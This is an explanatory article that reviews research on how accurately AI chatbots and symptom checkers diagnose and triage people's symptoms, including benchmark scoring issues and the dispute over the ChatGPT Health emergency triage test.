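# Using AI chatbots to diagnose your own symptoms: accuracy, trust and delayed care

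## What asking a chatbot about symptoms involves, and how its answers are judged

Self-diagnosis with an AI chatbot means describing symptoms to a conversational AI system and using the replies to judge what is wrong and whether to see a doctor. Many people use a general-purpose chatbot for this, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on large amounts of text to generate text. Symptom checkers, by contrast, are health websites and apps where users answer set questions and receive possible conditions, advice on where to seek care, or both.

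Patients looked symptoms up online long before chatbots existed. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Flashman reports a recurring theme from patient safety workshops in October 2026: patients now ask chatbots the questions they used to ask Google. Chatbots give them advice, often including what to do next, whereas search engines gave them pages to read. Such advice is close to what nurses and doctors call triage, which is deciding how urgently a person needs care. The resulting course of action, such as self-care, a routine appointment or an ambulance, is called the disposition.

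### From symptom to decision

In an invented case, a 34-year-old woman has felt dizzy on and off for two weeks. Her first step is to notice the dizziness and decide that it is a symptom rather than the effect of a bad night's sleep. If she puts it down to tiredness for ten days, no chatbot can influence what she does during that time.

Next she chooses what to type. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) filtered two large public collections of chatbot conversations down to about 11,000 in which people sought health information. The messages averaged around 18 words, and 55% of the conversations ended after a single exchange. People left out details that turned out to matter. One asked how to lower a laboratory value and mentioned only later that a clinician had called it genetic. About 23% of the messages that sought treatment advice were leading questions, naming a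 drug and asking whether it would work. These proportions are rough, because some of the conversations are years old and people who knew that others might read them may have written more guardedly.

For *CARE-BENCH*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) asked ChatGPT-5.5 in May 2026, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The reply opened with self-care (sit down, sip water, eat something light). It then advised calling 911 if the dizziness came with any of about a dozen red flags, which are symptoms or findings that suggest serious disease and call for prompt assessment. These included chest pain, confusion and trouble speaking. Next, it listed common causes, and it ended with four questions. Hua and colleagues think the reply should have led with the questions and a brief safety warning, because the word "dizzy" alone isn't enough to decide where or how soon someone should seek care. The reply as it stands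 has some merit, since a person having a stroke needs the red flags at once. But a dizzy reader has to get through close to 200 words before learning that the chatbot needs more information to advise them.

Chatbots often ask few questions. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on written cases in which the patient's information arrives bit by bit. When the right step was to ask for more, only 19% of replies mainly did that, and a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised the figure to 33.5%. The most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent visit to a doctor too early. The test's limit on reply length may have cut off some questions at the end, but it affected perhaps 14% of the replies to plain patient text, too few to explain such a low rate. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), reviewers also found that the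 most common fault in the answers was missing history-taking. For *MedRoundsQA* (2026), annotators reviewed 943 consultations in which a model had failed to reach the right diagnosis. In 30% of them, the model had never asked the few questions that reviewers thought decisive, such as whether a patient with possible heart failure gets breathless lying flat.

Interviewing the user improves a chatbot's accuracy. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a symptom chatbot that ran on Google's own Gemini. Four versions interviewed the user and one let the user lead. The interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate. An answer counted as accurate if its list of five conditions included the diagnosis the participant reported from a clinician.

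The user's replies can also change the advice, for example if the woman adds that it is probably nothing. *SIM-UT* (2026) reports tests in which simulated users played down their symptoms without adding any new facts, and the chatbots made their advice less urgent and ended the conversation. A chatbot deployed in Kenya kept its original advice in only 2 of 9 such scenarios. After the developers changed both its instructions and the software around the model, it kept the advice in all 9, so the problem looks fixable, at least with scripted users.

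The user still has to read the reply and pick out the relevant information. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP who took part in a randomised experiment with members of the public says that chatbots often mentioned the relevant condition somewhere in the conversation, but participants failed to notice or remember it.

Finally, she either acts on the reply or doesn't. Much depends on trust calibration, which is how closely her readiness to follow advice matches how often, and when, the advice is right. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Doctors worry most about false reassurance, in which a chatbot tells her that a serious problem is harmless or she concludes this herself. She can draw that conclusion even from a sound reply if she stops reading after the advice to sip water.

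### Fixed questions and free text

Many symptom checkers follow rules that doctors wrote in advance. Naved and Luo (2024), in *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems*, trace several American ones to the Schmitt–Thompson protocols, which 95% of US nurse call centres use. Such a protocol is a list of yes-or-no questions in order of urgency. The questions that would send an ambulance come first and those that end in home care come last, and the first "yes" settles the disposition. One question asks about vomit with red blood or black material in it, with an exception for a few red streaks on a single occasion. The same answers always bring back the same advice, and anyone can trace the advice to the answer that produced it. The price is that the tool takes in only what its questions cover. (Some symptom checkers work differently. Ada, for instance, estimates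 the probability of each disease and picks its next question accordingly.)

A chatbot accepts whatever the user types and builds its reply piece by piece, usually choosing each piece with some randomness, so the same message can produce different advice. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, ran 50 nurse-line cases through the model GPT-5.2 ten times each. The plain model changed its urgency band at least once in 20% of the cases. This fell to 6% in a hybrid system, where software made the same model answer the protocol's questions one by one and left the disposition to the fixed rule. Consistent answers were not always correct, as the plain model got 12 of the 50 cases wrong on all ten runs. The hybrid scored 98% on these cases in a single run, but that score should be discounted because the authors' firm is a development partner of the company that owns the protocol, and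 that company wrote the cases to fit it. The hybrid scored 41% and 58% on two outside sets of cases, and clinical experts judged that many of those descriptions had too little detail to settle without a further question.

When users describe symptoms in free text, the way they write can also affect the answer. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, rewrote clinical cases to sound more emotional or more hesitant, or to change or remove the patient's gender, and compared models with doctors. GPT-4o, now an old model, lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy when the language became more colourful. Some of the rewrites may have altered the case itself, so a fairer comparison includes only cases in which the doctors' majority view did not change. In those cases, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points on average across all the rewrites, and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.

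### Naming a condition and choosing what to do

Researchers score chatbots on two tasks. The first is naming the condition, often judged by whether the correct condition appears in the chatbot's differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. The second is choosing a disposition, which is where and how urgently the person should seek care. Advice that is less urgent than the case requires is called under-triage, and advice that is more urgent is called over-triage.

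A system can do well at diagnosis and badly at disposition, or the reverse. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) point out in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* that a person with severe chest pain and breathlessness should go to emergency care even while the cause is unknown, so the right disposition does not need a diagnosis. A correct diagnosis can also come with dangerous advice. Suppose a chatbot responds to a sudden, violent headache by listing migraine, tension headache and bleeding around the brain. If the patient has the bleed, the list scores as correct, but advice to lie down in a dark room would be dangerous. Unlike the list, which leaves room for error, a disposition is a single choice that has to allow for the worst condition listed, even an improbable one. In a test on respiratory questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety,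 triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, some replies contained relevant information about the disease but failed because they left out an essential warning sign.

Both tasks need a reference answer, which researchers use to score each response. Most tests use vignettes, short written patient cases, and doctors usually agree on the reference answer for each one. In the 19 studies that Kopka and colleagues reviewed, the most common method was for two or more doctors to rate each case independently and then discuss their disagreements, but some authors set the answers themselves and a few studies relied on one triage nurse. Doctors do not always agree, however. In the study by Gourabathina and colleagues, individual doctors agreed with the majority of three doctors in about 90% of decisions. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026),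 a clinician who reviewed cases without seeing the reference answers declined to pick an urgency level for one case, saying that the illness needed time to become apparent. A chatbot that scores 90% may therefore be about as close to the reference answer as a doctor would get.

Accuracy also depends on how many options the model has to choose from. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* offered the models emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The cases used by Janiszewski and colleagues spanned 14 dispositions, and plain GPT-5.2 chose the right disposition in 47% of them, compared with 67% when it only had to choose among broad bands of urgency. This difference alone means that percentages from different studies are seldom comparable.

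### What an alarm is worth

Even a good score can mislead, because most people who ask about a symptom have nothing serious. For example, if 20 of 1,000 users have a serious disease, a tool that misses 10% of them and wrongly alarms 20% of the other 980 will catch 18 cases and raise 196 false alarms.

Of the 20 people in 1,000 who are seriously ill, the tool then correctly alarms 18 and falsely reassures 2. It also needlessly alarms 196 of the other 980. About 8% of the 214 people it alarms are seriously ill. Its reassurance is far more dependable, since only 2 of the 786 people it reassures are seriously ill. Overall, the tool is right for 802 people in 1,000. A tool that told everyone to stay at home would be right for 980 but would miss all 20 who are seriously ill.

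The rarer the disease, the smaller the share of alarms that are correct, even if the tool stays the same. The table uses 10,000 users so that the counts are whole numbers.

| Seriously ill, per 10,000 users | Correctly alarmed | Falsely reassured | Needlessly alarmed | Share of alarmed users who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (as above) | 180 | 20 | 1,960 | 8.4% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 1,990 | 2.2% |
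| 10 | 9 | 1 | 1,998 | 0.4% |

These error rates are plausible. Given a brief instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 9.8% of Hua and colleagues' urgent test situations and recommended it in 16.5% of the others. Gemini Pro raised fewer false alarms (6%) but missed far more urgent situations (37%), which is the usual trade-off. More than half of GPT-5.5's urgent warnings were justified, partly because nearly one in five of the test situations (51 of 269) were urgent. With the same error rates and 20 urgent cases in 1,000, about a tenth of the warnings would be justified.

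### The two parts of diagnostic delay

Diagnostic delay is the time from first symptoms to correct diagnosis. It consists of the patient's delay in seeking care and the health system's delay afterwards. *The Aarhus statement* (Weller, Vedsted and colleagues, 2012), a set of definitions for cancer research, divides the patient's delay into the time taken to interpret a bodily change and the time taken to act on that interpretation. A chatbot can affect both directly. Once the patient sees a doctor, the chatbot's influence is indirect, because the doctor decides what to investigate. The patient may still ask for a test because a chatbot suggested it, or leave out a symptom because a chatbot explained it away.

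How much this limits a chatbot depends on the disease. In coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten that damages health slowly, most of the wait for a diagnosis comes after the first doctor's visit. Kårhus, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic Delay in Coeliac Disease*, surveyed members of the Danish patients' society and found a mean of 1.8 years from first symptom to first visit and a further 4.0 years to diagnosis. On those figures, a chatbot that sent every patient to a doctor on the first day would remove less than a third of the average wait, unless it also changed what happened at the visit. The dates rest on patients' memories, and means exaggerate the typical wait. In a Swedish survey, *Delay to celiac disease diagnosis and its implications*, the mean time from first visit to diagnosis was 5.8 years, but the median was one year.

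### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of study follows people from symptom to diagnosis. Kopka and colleagues found a high or unclear risk of bias in 17 of their 19 studies, most often because the vignettes were invented and tidier than the cases people bring to these tools. Breda and colleagues studied real users, but only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis. The chatbot's accuracy for the rest is unknown, and they would include anyone who stayed at home because it falsely reassured them. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* suggests that accuracy may be the wrong main outcome, and that the effect of the advice on safety and demand for care may matter more.

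| Kind of evidence | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on written cases | How often a system's answer matches the reference answer | What people type, how they read the reply, what they do |
| Randomised experiments with the public | Whether people choose better with a chatbot than without one | Real illness, since participants usually act out a scenario |
| Experiments on trust | Whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice | Decisions with real costs, such as a lost day's pay |
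| Studies of real patients with clinicians watching | How a system copes with real symptoms | What people do at home with nobody checking |
| Surveys, diaries and usage records | Who asks, what they ask, and what they report doing next | Whether the advice was right, and whether it caused what followed |
| Case reports and lawsuits | How one particular harm came about | How common such harm is, and how many people a chatbot helped |

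## Tests on written cases: symptom checkers and general-purpose chatbots

In a vignette test, researchers enter each case into the system and score its reply against the reference answer. Suppose one case describes a 58-year-old man who has been short of breath since the morning and whose left calf is swollen and sore. The correct advice is to go to an emergency department at once, because a blood clot may have travelled from his leg to his lungs. A chatbot replies that he may have pneumonia, a clot in the lung or a strained muscle, and that he should see a doctor today.

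Whether this reply passes depends on the scoring rule. Its diagnosis fails if researchers count only the first condition it lists, but passes if they accept any of the first three. Its advice counts as under-triage on a scale that separates "now" from "today", but passes if the only choices are seeing a professional and staying at home. Published studies have used all of these rules.

Symptom checkers ask questions that a short vignette may not answer. For *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, two doctors added details they expected the apps to ask about, such as when the complaint began and how bad the pain was. In most of the studies that Kopka and colleagues reviewed, one person entered the cases, so that person's reading of an ambiguous question could change the result.

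### The record of symptom checkers

In a 2015 study in The BMJ, Semigran and colleagues tested 23 free symptom checkers on 45 vignettes, which many later studies reused. A third of the cases needed emergency care, a third non-emergency care and a third only self-care. The tools put the correct diagnosis first 34% of the time and included it in their top 20 diagnoses 58% of the time, as I.M. Matters (2015) reported. When the same team gave 43 vignettes to physicians, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first 72% of the time, according to the review *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*.

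The tools did better at triage. Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, report that the tools in Semigran's study triaged 57% of cases correctly overall, with 80% for emergencies and 55% for non-emergency cases. Those numbers imply that the tools got only about a third of the self-care cases right, often advising a doctor's visit when none was needed. Overall accuracy ranged from 33% for the worst tool to 78% for the best.

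Wallace and colleagues reviewed ten studies of 48 symptom checkers. Average accuracy ranged from 19% to 38% for the first-listed diagnosis and from 49% to 90% for triage. The results depended heavily on the cases tested. WebMD, the most frequently tested tool, listed the correct diagnosis first in 53% of cases in one study and in 3% of hepatitis C cases in another. For eye conditions, it chose the right urgency in 88% of non-urgent cases but only 39% of emergencies.

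The 90% at the top of the triage range in Wallace and colleagues' review is questionable. It comes from a study of 200 cases by Gilbert and colleagues, for which Kopka and colleagues' later review gives an average triage accuracy of 25.9%. Gilbert and colleagues reported both safety and accuracy, so the two reviews probably used different measures. Overly cautious advice can count as safe without matching the reference answer. Without that study, the averages in Wallace and colleagues' review range from 49% to 67%.

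Symptom checkers made little progress at triage over five years. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* reports a median triage accuracy of 55.8% on Semigran's vignettes in 2020, against 59.1% in 2015. A good tool can do far better. In *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, a single symptom checker correctly triaged 91% of real cases that had reached regulators because of incorrect triage.

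These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on their own. *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* reports how 91 American adults with no medical background judged the same 45 vignettes. They chose the right level of care 60.9% of the time, against 58% for 15 symptom checkers, and most participants beat ten of the 15 tools. An average symptom checker would therefore not have helped most of these people overall, although the tools were good at spotting emergencies (about 81%).

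Kopka and colleagues' review compares symptom checkers, laypeople and early LLMs. Its LLM figures come from only four studies, mostly of GPT-3 and GPT-4, so they are not a reliable guide to current chatbots.

| Level of care the case needed | Symptom checkers | Early LLMs | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Non-emergency care | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

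Judging by the LLM column, the models seem to tell nearly everyone to see a doctor. That advice is right for almost every case in the middle row and looks cautious for someone with a cold, but it was not cautious enough for a third of the emergencies. Three of the four LLM studies used Semigran's cases or cases modelled on them. Semigran's cases had been public for years, so the models may have been trained on them.

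### Current chatbots on respiratory questions

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 in July 2026 on 150 respiratory questions, entered through the chatbots' ordinary websites. A hundred questions came from public patient enquiries, and an expert panel wrote the other 50. The panel rated each question's urgency on a five-level scale. A third were low risk (home care or a routine appointment), a third moderate risk (care the same day or within three days) and a third high risk (an ambulance or emergency department at once).

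Before anyone ran the models, the panel also listed the warning signs each reply had to mention and, where more than one level of urgency was reasonable, set the range it would accept. An exact match means the model gave the panel's preferred level, and an acceptable match means it gave another level in that range. Two respiratory doctors graded every reply without knowing which model had written it, and a third settled the important disagreements.

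| First round of replies | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 questions: exact match | 77.3% | 70.7% | 63.3% |
| All 150 questions: exact or acceptable match | 88.7% | 82.0% | 75.3% |
| All 150 questions: under-triage | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| All 150 questions: over-triage | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| 50 high-risk questions: exact or acceptable match | 84% | 72% | 62% |
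| 50 high-risk questions: under-triage | 8% | 16% | 22% |

All three models did worst on high-risk questions. The researchers called a reply clinically acceptable if it was accurate and safe, conveyed enough urgency, and covered the essential warning signs. ChatGPT-5.5 met that standard on 96% of low-risk questions but 78% of high-risk ones. For Grok 4.1, the figures were 88% and 58%. The most common serious faults were advising people with urgent symptoms to wait too long before seeking care, reassuring people who had described warning signs, and giving unsupported advice about prescription drugs or oxygen.

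The under-triage rates for high-risk questions are approximate. With only 50 questions, ChatGPT-5.5's 4 under-triaged cases are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 19%. The published counts are also inconsistent. ChatGPT-5.5 matched the panel on 42 high-risk questions and under-triaged 4. The other 4 replies must have given no clear advice, because a case that already needs emergency care can't be over-triaged. Yet the study reports only 2 such replies across all 150 questions, which leaves at least 2 unexplained. The counts for Gemini and Grok have similar gaps. If those 2 replies were under-triaged, ChatGPT-5.5's rate would rise from 8% to 12%. Even that is far below the 51.6% for emergencies that Hua and colleagues cite from another team's disputed test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product.

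The researchers repeated every question about ten days later. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that would lead to the same action 94% of the time, Gemini 89% and Grok 85%. Large changes, such as from emergency care to home care, were rare, occurring in 2 of the 150 pairs of answers for ChatGPT, 5 for Gemini and 8 for Grok. The companies may have altered the models between the rounds, so some of the changes may not be due to chance.

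Two features of the design limit how far the results apply to ordinary use. The researchers began each question with an instruction to the model that it was answering a patient and should be clear and concise, which few patients would type. They also graded only the first reply, even when it asked for more information, so a chatbot got no credit for asking questions that would have led it to the right advice.

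### The claim that chatbots misdiagnose 80% of early cases

In April 2026, the Business Standard newspaper article *Relying on AI for health advice?* (Rai, 2026) reported that chatbots had misdiagnosed more than 80% of early cases. The figure comes from *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), which measured something narrower. The team tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The newest models were GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. The team ran the tests in 2025 and left optional reasoning settings off.

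Models received each case in stages, first basics such as the patient's age, sex and symptoms, and later the examination findings and laboratory results. As the case progressed, a model had to give a differential diagnosis, choose tests, name the final diagnosis and plan treatment. Medical students compared its answers with the manual's answer key. The 80% failure rate counts any answer that was not entirely correct as a failure. A differential diagnosis was correct only if it named every condition in the key and none that the key ruled out.

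Under this rule, a chatbot can fail even if it names the disease the patient has. If the key for the breathless man listed a clot in the lung, pneumonia, heart failure and a collapsed lung, a reply with only the first three would fail. Errors on individual conditions also add up. Suppose a question has ten possible conditions and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It will get the whole list right about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰).

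Rao and colleagues' other results show that the models were often partly right. Their summary score plots a model's accuracy on five types of question as the corners of a pentagon, then measures its area as a share of the maximum. According to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, every model failed at differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. With accuracy below 20% on those questions, a model would have a summary score of less than 0.68, even with perfect marks on everything else. Grok 4 scored 0.78, which requires at least 45% on differential diagnosis. These results are consistent only if the summary score gave credit for partly correct lists of possible diagnoses.

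Accuracy was higher at the later stages. After adjusting for other factors, Rao and colleagues found that accuracy was about 8 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on choosing tests, and 13 points higher on the final diagnosis than on choosing tests. According to the press release, all the models named the final diagnosis correctly more than 90% of the time, whereas Rai reports failure rates of up to 40% at that stage. The extra information probably helped, but the final task also has only one right answer, while doctors can reasonably disagree about which of several conditions belong on an early list.

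Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too soon on a single answer. Their scoring alone cannot establish this, because a list fails whether it has one condition too many or one too few. They also had no doctors take the test, so nobody knows how often a doctor would reproduce the manual's lists exactly.

By contrast, a model outperformed attending physicians on 76 emergency-department cases in a study by Brodeur and colleagues in Science. Reviewers judged the answers without knowing who had produced them. At first triage, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 50% to 55% for the physicians, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. Its lead was greatest at this stage, when the least information was available. The reviewers assessed whether the answer was about right, which is closer to what a patient needs to know than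 whether a list of possible diagnoses is complete.

The early stage still matters more than the later ones to someone at home. The breathless man has no scan or blood test results to type in, so a high score on final diagnoses is a poor guide to the answer he would get.

### When information arrives in pieces

For CARE-BENCH, Hua and colleagues took 500 cases from medical dialogues, online consultations and patient messages. They used GPT-5.5 to rewrite each case so that the patient discloses information in one to three steps, and human reviewers checked the cases GPT-5.5 flagged. After each step, one of four actions is correct: asking for more information, advising self-care or monitoring, recommending a non-urgent appointment, or recommending urgent care.

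The 11 models chose the right action in 33% to 52% of the 269 situations in the main test when they received only the patient's words. Always recommending a non-urgent appointment would have scored 35%. Adding the short safety instruction raised the models' range to 46–64%.

The instruction mostly made models recommend a doctor more often. Without it, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to recommend professional care in 29% of the situations that needed it, compared with only 5% when given the instruction. But the share of the remaining situations in which it recommended care unnecessarily rose from 34% to 48%. In many of those remaining situations, the model should have asked a question first. Training a model on medical material did not guarantee better judgement. HuatuoGPT-o1, an open model built for healthcare, missed 86% of urgent situations without the instruction and 57% with it.

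CARE-BENCH is relevant to whether a lay reader could act on the advice, but no lay readers took part. GPT-5.5 classified each reply by which of the four actions it communicated. Two human reviewers checked 120 of these classifications. One agreed with GPT-5.5 on 95% and the other on 85%, and the hard cases were replies that mixed questions, self-care advice and a suggestion to see a doctor later. If a careful reviewer with a codebook reads one reply in seven differently from GPT-5.5, some worried patients will probably misread such replies too. Experiments with real readers would be needed to measure how many.

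More information did help the models in this test. On the public half of the cases, their average accuracy with the short instruction was 58% across all the disclosures and 74% on the last one alone. Part of the rise occurred because asking for more information, the step the models handled worst, is less often the right answer by the last disclosure. The models got every step right in only 35% of cases.

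In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found no such improvement in conversations between emergency nurses and patients. Software generated 425 of the conversations from real hospital records, and two emergency clinicians wrote another 50. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, had to choose one of five urgency levels after the first four turns, which contain the patient's main complaint, and again at four later points.

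The researchers measured agreement with the correct levels using a weighted kappa. Each error costs the square of its distance from the correct level, so an error of two levels costs four times as much as an error of one. Kappa is then

κ = 1 − (total cost of the model's errors ÷ total cost expected by chance),

which gives 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the complete hospital record. Every model did worse when given the conversations, and its agreement was no better after the whole conversation than after the first four turns. Deleting later turns made almost no difference, but deleting the opening turns did. A model like this might choose a level when the breathless man says he is short of breath, and not change it when he mentions his calf.

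GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 could identify red flags from the later turns when the researchers asked them to, but the models failed to use such details correctly when choosing a level. In the four open models, where the researchers could measure it, the typical probability given to the correct level fell to between about a half and a sixth of its starting value as the conversation went on. Turning on the models' reasoning modes did not fix the problem.

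Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on whatever comes first, but one of their results does not fully fit that label. When they moved the opening turns to the end of the conversation, agreement returned to its usual level once the models had received those turns. The models therefore seem to depend heavily on the main complaint, wherever it appears, although shuffling the turns also affected their scores.

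Three clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94 on 50 of the simulated conversations, far above GPT-5.5 (0.28), Claude Opus 4.6 (0.22) and the best model, Gemma-4-31B (0.30). Both the clinicians and the models could choose when to commit to an urgency level, and the clinicians usually waited longer. Software generated the conversations from cases with a known urgency level, and may have left clearer clues than real patients would. That would help explain the clinicians' high scores, but not why the models missed the clues. The setting is also easier than self-diagnosis in one respect, because a nurse asks the questions and measures the patient's vital signs.

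None of these four chatbot tests from 2026 (the respiratory study, Rao and colleagues' study, CARE-BENCH and Srirag and colleagues' study) included the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 families. These newer models may well do better, as newer releases generally did in Rao and colleagues' study. Triage seems to improve less consistently. On CARE-BENCH, with the short instruction, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 did at least as well overall as the larger and newer Claude Opus 4.7.

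### What a written case leaves out

Researchers usually remove much of the difficulty from a test before it begins. The respiratory team started with 228 questions and discarded 78. Some were duplicates or off topic, but 12 had too little clinical information, 18 depended on scans or laboratory results that were not available, and 10 had no reference answer the experts could agree on. These exclusions make the scoring fair, but they also remove the vague and puzzling questions that a person at home might most want help with.

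The writer of a vignette has also decided which details matter. The breathless man's case includes his swollen calf because a doctor knows that the two symptoms together suggest a clot. The man may think he pulled a muscle last week and never mention the swelling. A model that scores perfectly on the written case could still miss the clot when he describes his symptoms himself.

Some researchers have tried to test chatbots on queries closer to what people type. Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?*, had 34 people at an American university put 212 real or imagined health queries to chatbots in autumn 2024. Doctors judged 76% of the replies valid (85% for GPT-4o and 74% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old models). They rated about a third of all the replies as potentially harmful to at least a moderate degree. The queries were not typical of everyday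 use, because the study was a competition with a $1,000 prize for the entrant whose submissions drew the highest harm ratings, which gave some participants a reason to provoke bad answers. Only one doctor rated each reply.

Even with better wording, the reader still decides whether to seek care. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) used cases that real patients had written while making that decision, and found that participants' accuracy stayed at about 54% after they saw ChatGPT's advice. A vignette test assesses only the chatbot's reply, so it would miss a man who reads "see a doctor today" but waits until Monday because his surgery closes at six.

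Urgency scales also work better for sudden illness than for disease that develops slowly. For someone with months of bloating and tiredness, "see your doctor at some point" may be the correct advice, and a chatbot that gave it would get full marks even if it didn't mention coeliac disease or the blood test that could detect it.

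## The ChatGPT Health triage test and the dispute over its result

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team led from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, began testing it on invented patient cases. On 23 February, the journal Nature Medicine published their finding that the tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Lin repeated the figure to American family doctors in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, along with the study's total of 960 responses. The emergencies involved only two patients, each described in two versions, but a reader could easily assume that the 52% came from hundreds of emergencies.

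### How the test worked

For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs, examination results and blood tests. The team entered each of the 60 vignettes 16 times, for a total of 960 responses, changing up to four details: the patient's race, their sex, whether someone else had commented on the symptoms, and whether an obstacle such as poor insurance made it hard to get care.

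Three doctors used clinical guidelines to set the reference answers on a four-level scale:

- A: home care is enough
- B: an appointment in the next few weeks
- C: a medical assessment in 24–48 hours
- D: emergency care immediately

The doctors accepted only one level for half of the vignettes, the "clear" cases, and two neighbouring levels for the other half, the "edge" cases.

The prompt, printed in the supplement to Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper, required the chatbot to rely only on the information in the message, explain itself in at most 150 words, pick one letter and state its confidence as a percentage. If it would normally ask a question first, it had to choose a letter anyway. Much of the later dispute is about these instructions.

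The table gives the share of correct answers in the clear cases.

| Reference answer | Scenarios | Responses | Correct, all | Correct, with findings | Correct, symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | 65.6% | 4.7% |
| B: within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 96.9% | 89.1% |
| C: within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 86.2% | 67.5% |
| D: emergency department | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 43.8% | 53.1% |

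Ramaswamy and colleagues describe this as an inverted U, with good advice in the middle of the scale and poor advice at both ends. The poor result at the top end depends on which emergencies they included.

### Two patients behind the 52%

The first patient is a 36-year-old man with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used his rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with findings, his oxygen is a little low, he can blow out air at only about 60% of his usual best rate, and his blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised. The carbon dioxide is the most worrying finding because hard breathing normally lowers it, so a rise suggests he is tiring. The second patient is a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes and early diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic.

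ChatGPT Health under-triaged these two men in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), each time choosing C instead of D. Of those errors, 28 were in the asthma case, in 13 of the 16 responses with findings and 15 of the 16 without. The other 5 were in the ketoacidosis case, all among the 16 responses with findings.

ChatGPT Health's explanations for the asthma patient are the most troubling part of the study. In one response, it called his raised carbon dioxide an early sign that he was not breathing well enough, then added that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure and that he could still speak in full sentences. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the chatbot had trouble with cases that had an "element of time". On this account, it assesses how ill the man is now and gives too little weight to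 the risk that he will get worse.

The 64 responses are not 64 independent cases. Sixteen of them describe the same wheezing man with the same findings, and changing his race or his insurance does not change his lungs. If the chatbot misjudges him once, it will probably misjudge him again. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of responses by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of responses per vignette and ρ measures how alike the answers to one vignette are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different vignettes) to 1 (identical). Here m is 16 and the published counts give a ρ of about 0.62, so the divisor is about 10. The 64 responses therefore carry about as much information as six independent ones. Even six is generous, since the four vignettes describe only two men. In the published peer review of Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper, a reviewer made a similar point about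 the whole study, objecting that the product had not really faced 960 separate tests. The authors agreed.

Reviewers also worried about the small number of emergencies, so the team added four textbook ones on 27 January: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the wall of the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across all six emergencies, it was right in 159 of 192 responses (83%), compared with 77% on the cases that needed a doctor within 24–48 hours, so the inverted U no longer drops at the emergency end. OpenAI may have updated the model between the two rounds, but the choice of conditions is enough to explain the difference. The under-triage rate would have been 88% if asthma had been the only emergency tested, and zero if it had been stroke.

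The 83% is no better as an estimate of how often the product recognises emergencies. One reviewer noted that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than consult a chatbot. That seems more true of a stroke than of asthma that has been worsening since the morning. Slow emergencies may therefore make up a larger share of the emergencies people bring to a chatbot than of the six listed here.

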